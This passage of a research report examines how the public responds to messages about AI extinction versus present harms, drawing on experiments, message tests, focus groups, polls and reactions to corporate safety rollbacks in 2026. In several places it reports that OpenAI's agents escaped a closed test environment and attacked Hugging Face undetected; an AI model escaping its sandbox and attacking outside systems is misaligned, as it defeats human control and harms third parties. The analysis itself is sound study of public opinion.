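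The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm in the second experiment. Its adjusted p-value is so close to 0.05 that the fall still counts as some evidence of an effect. The third experiment was larger and found a small rise instead, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 (calculated from the reported p-value). That rules out a fall as large as 0.42 among its American participants, but not a much smaller one. The third experiment had no British participants, so it can't show whether the earlier fall was partly a British reaction.

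Even a real fall in perceived impact might not mean that people cared less. After five headlines about the end of humanity, a reader might rate biased hiring software lower on the same ten-point scale because it seems less serious by comparison, but could still want the government to fix it as much as before.

These results are good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make readers lose interest in present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading a handful of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They also didn't test whether talk of extinction takes newspaper space or legislative time away from present harms, so all ten rows of the table are compatible with that version of the distraction hypothesis.

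### Whether people doubt extinction or discount it

In all groups of the third experiment, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and they thought existential harm was less likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The question about impact asks people to suppose that the harm happens, which removes the probability p from the earlier formula and leaves the weight w and the size of the harm m. Since the two kinds of harm differ in p and hardly differ in the rest, people may give extinction less attention mainly because they doubt it will happen, rather than because they discount it.

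However, the equal ratings for impact are hard to interpret. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, while biased software or misinformation would kill far fewer. Someone who accepts this and still considers them equally significant seems to give each death from extinction very little weight. Alternatively, the scale may be too short to show the difference. A participant who has already given misinformation a nine can rate extinction only one point higher, even if she thinks it is a million times worse. The ratings are compatible with severe discounting and with none, so they suggest that p is one cause of the gap but don't rule out w as another.

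Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. But they base this on ratings of capability and likelihood, which are closer to probability estimates than to concern as the polls measure it. Their conclusion doesn't conflict with Quinnipiac's later finding that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, because people can worry about something they consider less likely than misinformation.

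Research on extinction from any cause also suggests that people take it seriously. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that participants saw preventing extinction as a priority for society that deserved far more resources. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. With eight billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who believed the estimate and did this calculation would rank extinction above almost every other problem. The polls on salience suggest that few people rank it that high, at least when the cause is AI. They may give extinction a low weight, or they may not calculate expected deaths at all.

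### Longer articles and a public talk

Longer texts may change people's minds more than headlines do. In May 2024, other researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to one of three groups. One group read an invented news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, another read an article of about the same length on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The risk article covered fairly concrete harms, including surveillance and students who might no longer learn to write.

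Participants then rated AI's future effect on five areas, such as jobs and health care, on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the control group, readers of the risk article gave ratings 0.80 points more negative, and readers of the benefit article gave ratings 0.40 points more positive. The risk article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points (p = 0.008). Its readers agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. The benefit article had no significant effect on either measure.

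The articles changed people's opinions of AI more than their opinions of what to do about it, possibly because many people already supported regulation and had little room to move up the scale. The result for the benefit article may be more useful for understanding rollbacks, because a company that defends a weaker safety policy by talking about cures and cheaper services might make people like AI more without making them want fewer rules.

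The groups may not have been fully comparable, however. The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. Those who remained in the other two groups were probably more patient readers, who may have different opinions about AI. The risk article also combined several harms, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds.

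A single sentence changes opinion much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, some participants read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the fearful one, and 58% among those who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing machines from films, but the pictures made no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that films have left people with fears that campaigners only need to remind them of.

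Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an hour-long talk and discussion about extinction, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and the middle person only had to move up one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer.

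The event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend. People who have heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was also the speaker, a co-author of the book and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this danger. Still, of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This fits the experiments with headlines. Arguments about extinction may have the most effect on people who haven't heard them before, and most voters haven't.

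### Asking people to choose between messages

Campaigners can choose between messages faster by testing many at once than by running a separate experiment on each. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

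They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question shows a respondent a few messages and asks which is the most compelling and which the least. Here, each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each. The number of times an average message appeared was therefore

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,540

or between three and four times per person. Such repetition lets researchers compare 18 messages using a fairly small sample. It also prevents respondents from calling every message excellent, as they often do when they rate messages one by one.

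A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,540 times and people chose it as most compelling 1,100 times and least compelling 700 times, its score would be (1,100 − 700) / 3,540, or about 0.11. A score of zero means people chose the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

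MaxDiff shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero however good the messages are. Some of the 18 would score below zero even if all of them got people to sign a petition, and some would score above zero even if none had any effect.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording.

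Wording mattered a good deal for mental health. One message, about an AI therapist that left the user unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was zero without it. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can change a ranking, and better-written messages about existential risk might have been more effective.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to tangible harms and not to abstract ones, but the ranking of the themes only partly supports this. An attack with a weapon of mass destruction is an abstract harm, yet that theme did better than mental health, where some victims have already been identified. The weapons theme appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who may see such an attack as a matter of national security. The polls suggested that job losses are also fairly abstract for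 most people. Familiarity might explain the ranking at least as well as concreteness does, because voters have long heard politicians talk about jobs and weapons.

The winning theme also may not lead to much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore win a comparison because it describes a worry people already have, without giving them a reason to write to a legislator.

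#### A British experiment

In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, planned to test messages by randomly assigning people to different AI harms and measuring both their intentions and their real behaviour. In March 2026, it completed an experiment with 3,467 British adults, who read about different AI harms. Their willingness to act was highest for environmental harm, which scored 100, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

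This makes it less likely that extinction came last in the American test because of a quirk of MaxDiff or a few badly written messages. The case for jobs as the best theme is weaker, since they came first in the United States but around the middle in Britain. The two tests used different methods and offered different themes. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include the environment, for example, and a theme can come first simply because a stronger one wasn't tested.

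### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, and may defend themselves by dismissing the message. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves ever faster feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and a machine takeover is hard to relate to.

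These explanations have different consequences for discounting. If people underestimate how fast AI is improving, their estimate of p will be too low, and a good explanation of the trend could correct it. Avoidance is harder to classify because a person who changes the subject whenever extinction comes up may believe in the danger and care about it a great deal, but would look indifferent in a survey.

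None of the three explanations has direct support from experiments on AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit. The first, reminders of death, also fits their results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, as do stories about teenagers who killed themselves, which focus group participants brought up repeatedly. If reminders of death were the main problem, both themes should have done poorly, as extinction did.

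Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample to the third explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though no such war had happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people then alive remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. On this view, people can take an unprecedented catastrophe seriously if something similar has already happened on a smaller scale.

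### From present harms to future ones

An event of that kind involving AI occurred in the summer of 2026, while the message-testing firm Engagious was holding separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to record their reaction to each part. The firm published its results as *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

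In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers which had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real.

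The firm recommends a script that begins with current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then describes the Hugging Face attack, moves on to future catastrophes, and ends with specific laws. The attack connects the current problems to the future catastrophes because it was a real event with an identifiable victim, and it also showed AI systems doing on a small scale what people fear they might do on a larger one.

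If the story did change people's minds, it probably did so by making catastrophe seem more likely. The conservatives had objected in July that catastrophe was implausible, and the availability heuristic predicts that people judge an event more likely when an example, such as the attack, comes easily to mind. This explanation agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi found when they asked about likelihood and impact separately. It also suggests that some people who seem not to care about catastrophe are waiting for evidence that it could happen.

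But the focus groups can't establish this. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and it changed more than the warnings between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. It doesn't report how many people took part. It also didn't test the reverse order, so a script that began with catastrophe and the Hugging Face attack might have done just as well.

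Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that may matter more than the order of the script. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a way for companies to switch off an AI in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. People may therefore want to keep a safeguard for reasons unrelated to the danger it was designed for, such as a feeling that companies should test what they sell.

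#### A concrete description of an abstract harm

Communication specialists often recommend concrete language, but a concrete description is different from a concrete harm. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide to talking about AI and inequality, recommends using examples from areas such as housing and policing because people find abstract discussion of AI hard to grasp. A good example names the decision an AI system is making, the data it uses and the people it harms. The institute's earlier research had found that people had a poor understanding of what AI is, and its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people that the institute ran to find a definition they could use.

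Campaigners can follow this advice even when the harm hasn't happened yet. They could describe a particular test that a company used to run, the step in making a virus that the test covered, and what someone might now do with the company's model. The harm would still be abstract, since nobody could name its victims, but the description would be as concrete as a story about a housing application. The message tests don't separate the effect of the harm itself from the effect of how it is described. Existential risk may have come last because people care less about such harms, or because writers tend to describe them in phrases such as "loss of control".

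### How the experiments and the message tests can both be right

Experiments with a control group test whether a message works better than no message, while MaxDiff tests whether it works better than other messages. A message can easily pass one test and fail the other, as in this invented example.

| Message | People who would sign a petition | Improvement over no message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | None |
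| Extinction | 15% | 5 points |
| Children | 20% | 10 points |
| Jobs | 22% | 12 points |

In the table, the extinction message increases support by half compared with no message, but it would probably come last if people were asked to choose between the three messages. A campaigner who can afford only one advertisement should choose the jobs message. However, nothing in the table suggests that front-page news coverage of extinction reduces support.

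The two methods also measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi asked what people believed about AI, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make them act. Someone might believe that AI could end humanity but do nothing because she can't think of anything that would help, and someone else might sign a petition about AI and jobs without having changed his mind. People also can't perfectly predict what will move them to act, so their MaxDiff answers are only a rough guide to their behaviour.

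Together, these results suggest that campaigners who talk about extinction don't much hurt the cause of people who talk about present harms, but that they may be using a weaker message. The choice of message matters when a campaign has little money or a legislator will listen for only five minutes, but it matters much less in a book or a long interview, which has room for both kinds of harm.

#### The sponsors' aims

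Most of the message tests come from people who want stronger AI regulation and designed the tests to help them get it. The Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State worked together on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to find ways of mobilising the public. Social Change Lab intended its results for AI safety campaigners and their funders. Engagious doesn't name a client, but its report presents its most important result as a compelling story in favour of safety rules.

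These aims would not all bias the results in the same direction. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and want governments to prevent it, so they had no obvious interest in finding that people dislike messages about it. But they had psychological reasons to expect that result, and they treat the message test as confirming it. People who expect a message to fail may write it less well without noticing. Independent researchers could check this cheaply by asking people who believe in the extinction message to write their own versions, then rerunning the test.

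Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, and participants rejected many of its claims about health, food and the economy. This may show that people are sceptical of the industry, but in a real debate the company's opponents would write their own script, with better research and a larger budget. In the experiment with news articles, by contrast, the article on AI's benefits made people more optimistic.

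### How a frame affects which rules people defend

A campaign needs people to support a particular rule as well as feel concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about present harms can lead to rules that also prevent catastrophes. A death linked to a chatbot might persuade legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also be useful against more dangerous systems. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might pass only a narrow rule, such as an age limit for chatbots.

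The same problem could arise in reverse when a company weakens a policy. Suppose a campaign wins public support for safety testing by talking about children, and the company then drops its tests for biological weapons but keeps those for child safety. Supporters who joined because of their children may see nothing to object to, and the company can truthfully tell them that the tests they care about are still in place. A campaign that had also explained the biological danger would have a better chance of keeping their support. The headline experiments suggest that explaining this danger wouldn't have made people much less worried about children, although Hoes and Gilardi didn't test that combination directly.

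Nearly all of the texts in this research were one-sided, but when a company drops a safeguard, people will usually also hear its defence. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the United States restrained its own companies, nothing would make China do the same. They might sympathise with a company that blamed Chinese competition for dropping a safeguard. Yet most of these men also supported a binding international agreement, so they may have objected to America acting alone more than to the safeguards themselves.

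## How the public reacted to real rollbacks and incidents

In the last week of February 2026, two AI companies made decisions that worried many people who follow AI safety. On the 24th, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On the 27th, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which critics linked to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Unusually many people deleted ChatGPT after the announcement, while Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States.

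The two decisions differed in many ways besides how concrete their harms were, so the public's different reactions are weak evidence that people discount abstract harms relative to concrete ones.

### What Anthropic changed and why

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it with stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, which implied a pause whenever the protection wasn't ready. The third version of the policy dropped that wording.

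Anthropic also turned some of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry, including one to make its models secure enough that a foreign government couldn't steal their weights. It no longer promises to explain how it has reduced the risks before using a model that can do a junior researcher's job. However, it kept all its existing safeguards. It added a public report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

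In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gave three main reasons for changing the policy. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed so many of the quick tests that Anthropic couldn't call the risk low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic feared falling behind less careful rivals. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

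These reasons combine competition with new evidence, but none of them implies that a catastrophe has become less likely.

### What OpenAI agreed to and why

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused, President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

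OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the military needs good AI models and that the company wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. It said it had kept the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety systems switched on and its staff involved.

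Critics doubted that these limits would hold. The contract allows all lawful uses, and it bars the AI from directing weapons on its own only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that the Pentagon can change its own policies (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. Bullock couldn't settle the matter because OpenAI had published only part of the contract, saying government rules prevented it from releasing the rest. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the limits would work.

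The agreement is therefore not clearly a rollback. OpenAI maintains it gave up nothing, and it had reversed its earlier ban on military use in a separate decision. Some people who deleted ChatGPT may have thought the company had abandoned a safeguard, while others may have objected to any work for the Pentagon.

### How many people left ChatGPT

The best data come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people use mobile apps. The table gives some of the figures that *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported in the first days of March.

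| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls in the US, 28 February | +295% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily uninstalls, average for 28 February to 3 March | +200% | The previous 30 days |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February | +775% | The day before |
| ChatGPT downloads in the US, 28 February | −13% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily users in the US, 1 March | −2% | The previous week |
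| Claude downloads in the US, 28 February | +51% | The day before |

The largest percentages describe fairly small numbers. Lee also reports that one-star reviews doubled on Sunday, 1 March, and then rose by 480% to just over 5,000 on Monday. If all these percentages refer to the same count, the number on the Friday before the boycott was about

5,000 / (5.8 × 2 × 8.75) ≈ 49

So Saturday's 775% jump was from about 50 reviews to about 430. Monday's 5,000 was much larger, but still tiny for an app with hundreds of millions of users.

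Saturday's 13% fall in downloads roughly cancelled out Friday's 14% rise, leaving downloads about 1% below Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 ≈ 0.99).

Uninstalls can triple without much effect on the number of users, because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If one user in a thousand normally does so each day, tripling that rate for four days would lose the app an extra 0.8% of its users. Someone who deletes the app can also keep using ChatGPT in a browser or keep paying for a subscription. Lee's figures cover only the first four days, during which users were clearly angry but few seem to have left.

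QuitGPT, the group behind the boycott, claimed much larger numbers. In early March, it said that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, explains that this figure included people who had only shared a message about the boycott, but Common Dreams reported it as the number of people who had cancelled their subscriptions or stopped using ChatGPT. The group's claim later rose to 2.5 million, which again included shared messages, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

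Claude gained more than ChatGPT lost, at least relative to its size. Its US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. On Monday, it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people a day signed up that week. Sensor Tower's estimates also show rapid growth.

### Who objected to Anthropic's change

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge caused no visible loss of customers. Claude ranked sixth among free apps in Apple's US store on 25 February, the day after the announcement (El-Taher, 2026), and fourth on 26 February. But these rankings reflect new downloads, so they can't show whether existing users left.

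Specialists in AI safety and policy reacted most strongly, and many of them thought Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus when he sailed past the Sirens. He had questioned them because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward.

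Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the old policy was binding, but pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. The policy's second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. thezvi replied that this exception sounded like an emergency measure, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first.

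In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Another commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the change without mentioning that Anthropic's leaders stood to make a lot of money.

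Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that it was better than the alternatives. Keeping the pledge would have meant either pausing and falling behind, or using the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Dropping the pledge openly at least avoided that pretence. They still saw two serious drawbacks. A published report admitting to high risk won't alarm governments nearly as much as a pause, which would have been a convincing signal that the danger was real. Other companies might also weaken their own policies without matching Anthropic's new reports.

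Some specialists went further in defending the decision. The researcher davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that this was no longer plausible. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

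One participant noticed that the critics tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while the defenders talked about consequences. This resembles the distinction between an audience cost and dislike of the resulting policy. The critics cared about the danger, but much of their anger was about breaking the promise, and some agreed that keeping it would have been a mistake.

These specialists' reactions show that an abstract harm can provoke a strong response from people who believe the harm is real and know what the company had promised. An equally well-informed general public might react differently, because people who follow AI safety closely are unusual in many other ways. The specialists' beliefs about p also affected their judgment. Williams and Freund worried less than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they thought the pledge had done little to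 reduce the danger.

### Whether abstractness explains the difference

The simplest explanation for the different reactions is that people care less about catastrophe than about surveillance and killer robots. The lack of an identifiable victim can't explain why users reacted to OpenAI's agreement and apparently not to the other decision, because the agreement also risked an abstract harm. When people deleted ChatGPT, nobody could name anyone the military would spy on with OpenAI's models, or say whether it would spy on anyone. Mass surveillance also spreads its harm over many people.

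The harms also differed in how familiar, immediate and likely they seemed. Most Americans can imagine government surveillance happening to them soon, with existing technology. A catastrophe caused by a future AI model seems more distant and, to many people, less likely. If that explains the difference in reactions, users may have doubted that the catastrophe would happen rather than given it less weight.

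There are also several explanations that have little to do with the kind of harm.

#### Opportunism

Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier in the week, and then took over the business Anthropic had lost by defending it. Common Dreams quotes an AI consultant, Mark Gadala-Maria, who pointed out this reversal and asked, "How can anyone trust this guy?" Kahn reports that Altman admitted the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". The experiments on corporate hypocrisy suggest that this order of events is especially damaging.

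On 2 March, OpenAI announced new contract language that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. Days earlier, its head of national security partnerships had said that OpenAI couldn't protect against the government buying such data. The change provides a rough test of why users had left. If surveillance was the main reason, some of the anger should have faded, but uninstalls rose by a further 8% on 3 March. This fits the idea that users distrusted the company more than they feared a particular use of its models. But one day is a short time, and many users may not have heard about the new language or believed it.

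Anthropic had also broken a pledge, but one that the public is much less likely to have known about. An ordinary user can understand that Altman supported a rival and then took the rival's contract. The same user would have to know what a responsible scaling policy is to feel betrayed by Anthropic.

#### Party politics

After Trump attacked Anthropic, using Claude became a way to oppose him. The ChatGPT boycott also had political aims beyond AI. NDTV quotes the QuitGPT website as saying that making an example of ChatGPT would send a signal to "ICE enablers", meaning companies that help the US immigration enforcement agency.

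Three polls suggest that the parties quickly moved apart. In the first, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Trump's attack, and reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The other two are from YouGov (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), which surveyed 1,541 registered voters.

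| Poll | Dates | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February | Companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their AI | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov | 6–9 March | Companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their AI | 64% | 24% |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | Sides with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | 78% | 14% |

The gap between the parties grew from 15 points to 40 and then 64. Some of the increase comes from differences in the questions, because the last one named a member of Trump's cabinet. Still, before the attack, 65% of Republicans in the ITIF poll agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even if the government disagrees.

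YouGov's results may also help explain why so many people deleted ChatGPT while the number of daily users hardly changed. Among people who called themselves very liberal, 71% had used AI, but only 18% used it regularly. Among the very conservative, 61% had used it and 28% used it regularly. Many liberals could therefore delete the app without giving up much. But none of these polls measured who had joined the boycott, so this is a guess.

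Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation. Independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17% in the Change Research poll, and a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company's stand against the government deserved applause. But when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, no president attacked or defended the decision, so people had no party position to follow.

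#### News coverage

Publications outside the specialist press covered Anthropic's change, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *TIME* and PC Gamer. According to thezvi, nearly all mainstream coverage presented the change as Anthropic abandoning its core safety promises, so if the company escaped criticism, lenient coverage was not the reason.

The Pentagon dispute was probably a bigger story than the pause pledge, with a deadline, a presidential order and two famous rivals, and it replaced the pledge in the news within three days. Even so, 56% of respondents in ITIF's survey said they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. An obscure policy document would have reached even fewer people.

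#### Somewhere else to go

People angry with OpenAI could download Claude for free. Some ChatGPT users posted instructions for switching to it, and Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories from other AI assistants. QuitGPT argued that a boycott could work because AI companies had to compete for customers.

A Claude user who was upset about the pause pledge had no such choice, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's assessment that July. Switching to ChatGPT would have made little sense as a protest against weak safety commitments. Claude also had fewer users who could protest, since ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users. To compare the two reactions fairly, researchers would need to know what share of Claude's users deleted the app between 24 and 26 February.

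#### Credit for refusing the Pentagon

Even that comparison would be flawed, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already public when the company dropped the pledge. ITIF asked about it the next day. Some users who disliked the new safety policy may have stayed because they admired the company's stand on surveillance. thezvi, who thought Anthropic had broken its promises, still gave it credit for opposing the Pentagon.

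New customers would also have hidden any losses. Claude had been growing before the dispute, helped by Super Bowl advertisements in early February. It was 42nd in Apple's store before they ran, then rose into the top ten and stayed there. If a few thousand people had deleted Claude in protest, the app rankings would not have shown it.

#### Google's earlier change

Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge against using AI for weapons and surveillance is a useful comparison. It risked the same kinds of harm as OpenAI's agreement and was more clearly a rollback, but Google didn't take over a contract from a rival it had just defended. If data from that month showed that people deleted the Gemini app at several times the usual rate, the harms themselves would seem to matter most. If uninstalls hardly changed, the circumstances of OpenAI's deal would be a better explanation.

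Neither result would be decisive. Many people depend on Google for email and search as well as AI, so leaving the company is much harder than switching chatbots. But Gemini is as easy to delete as ChatGPT, so comparing the two apps would be more informative than comparing the companies.

The events of February 2026 don't yet establish that people discount abstract harms. Opportunism and party politics explain at least as much of the reaction to OpenAI, and many people probably never heard that Anthropic had dropped its pledge.

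### Searches after Adam Raine's death

Search data differ from survey answers because people usually don't expect anyone to see what they search for, so they have no reason to try to sound respectable. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine and similar cases, and then rose. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction and an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

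The Raine case is probably the best real-world evidence that a concrete harm gets more attention than an abstract one. Raine was an identifiable victim, and his parents blamed a particular company. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the story was easy to remember and that parents could relate it to their own children. The case also fits the prediction that people react to a weakened safeguard only after a victim comes forward.

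The comparison has several weaknesses. The lawsuit raised an obvious legal question, so people who read about it had a reason to look up regulation. Readers of a one-sentence warning about extinction may have nothing further to search for, and even those worried about the subject might not think to type a phrase as odd as "AI extinction". A fairer comparison would use searches for "AI regulation" after both kinds of story. Those searches did stay near zero after the warnings about extinction, which supports Trippenbach and colleagues, but the warnings didn't always come with a proposed law.

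Search interest described as "near zero" could still mean thousands of people searching each month. Google Trends, the most common source of such data, usually gives a phrase's popularity as a percentage of its highest level, so a sudden peak makes every earlier month look tiny. The start of the school year might also have contributed to the rise, because students look for essay topics in late August and September. Researchers could check this by looking for a similar rise in other years.

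Searching also takes only a few seconds and requires no commitment. A parent may look up AI regulation after reading about Raine, decide that existing rules are adequate, and never think about it again. The data show that the story made people curious about regulation, which is a step toward salience but well short of political pressure.

### Opinion after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither company knew about it at first. The attack gave people a real example of AI systems escaping human control. If people neglect that danger mainly because they can't think of an example, the attack should have made them more worried.

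The Straits Times reports that 39% of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. Only 11% thought the impact was positive.

But the rise is small enough to be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had about the same number and both were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for the change between them is

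1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The observed rise was three points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 36% to 39%, each poll would need about 4,100 respondents.

It also isn't very surprising that the latest figure is the highest. If Reuters/Ipsos had asked the question every month from March to September and opinion had never changed, the September figure would still have been the highest about one time in seven.

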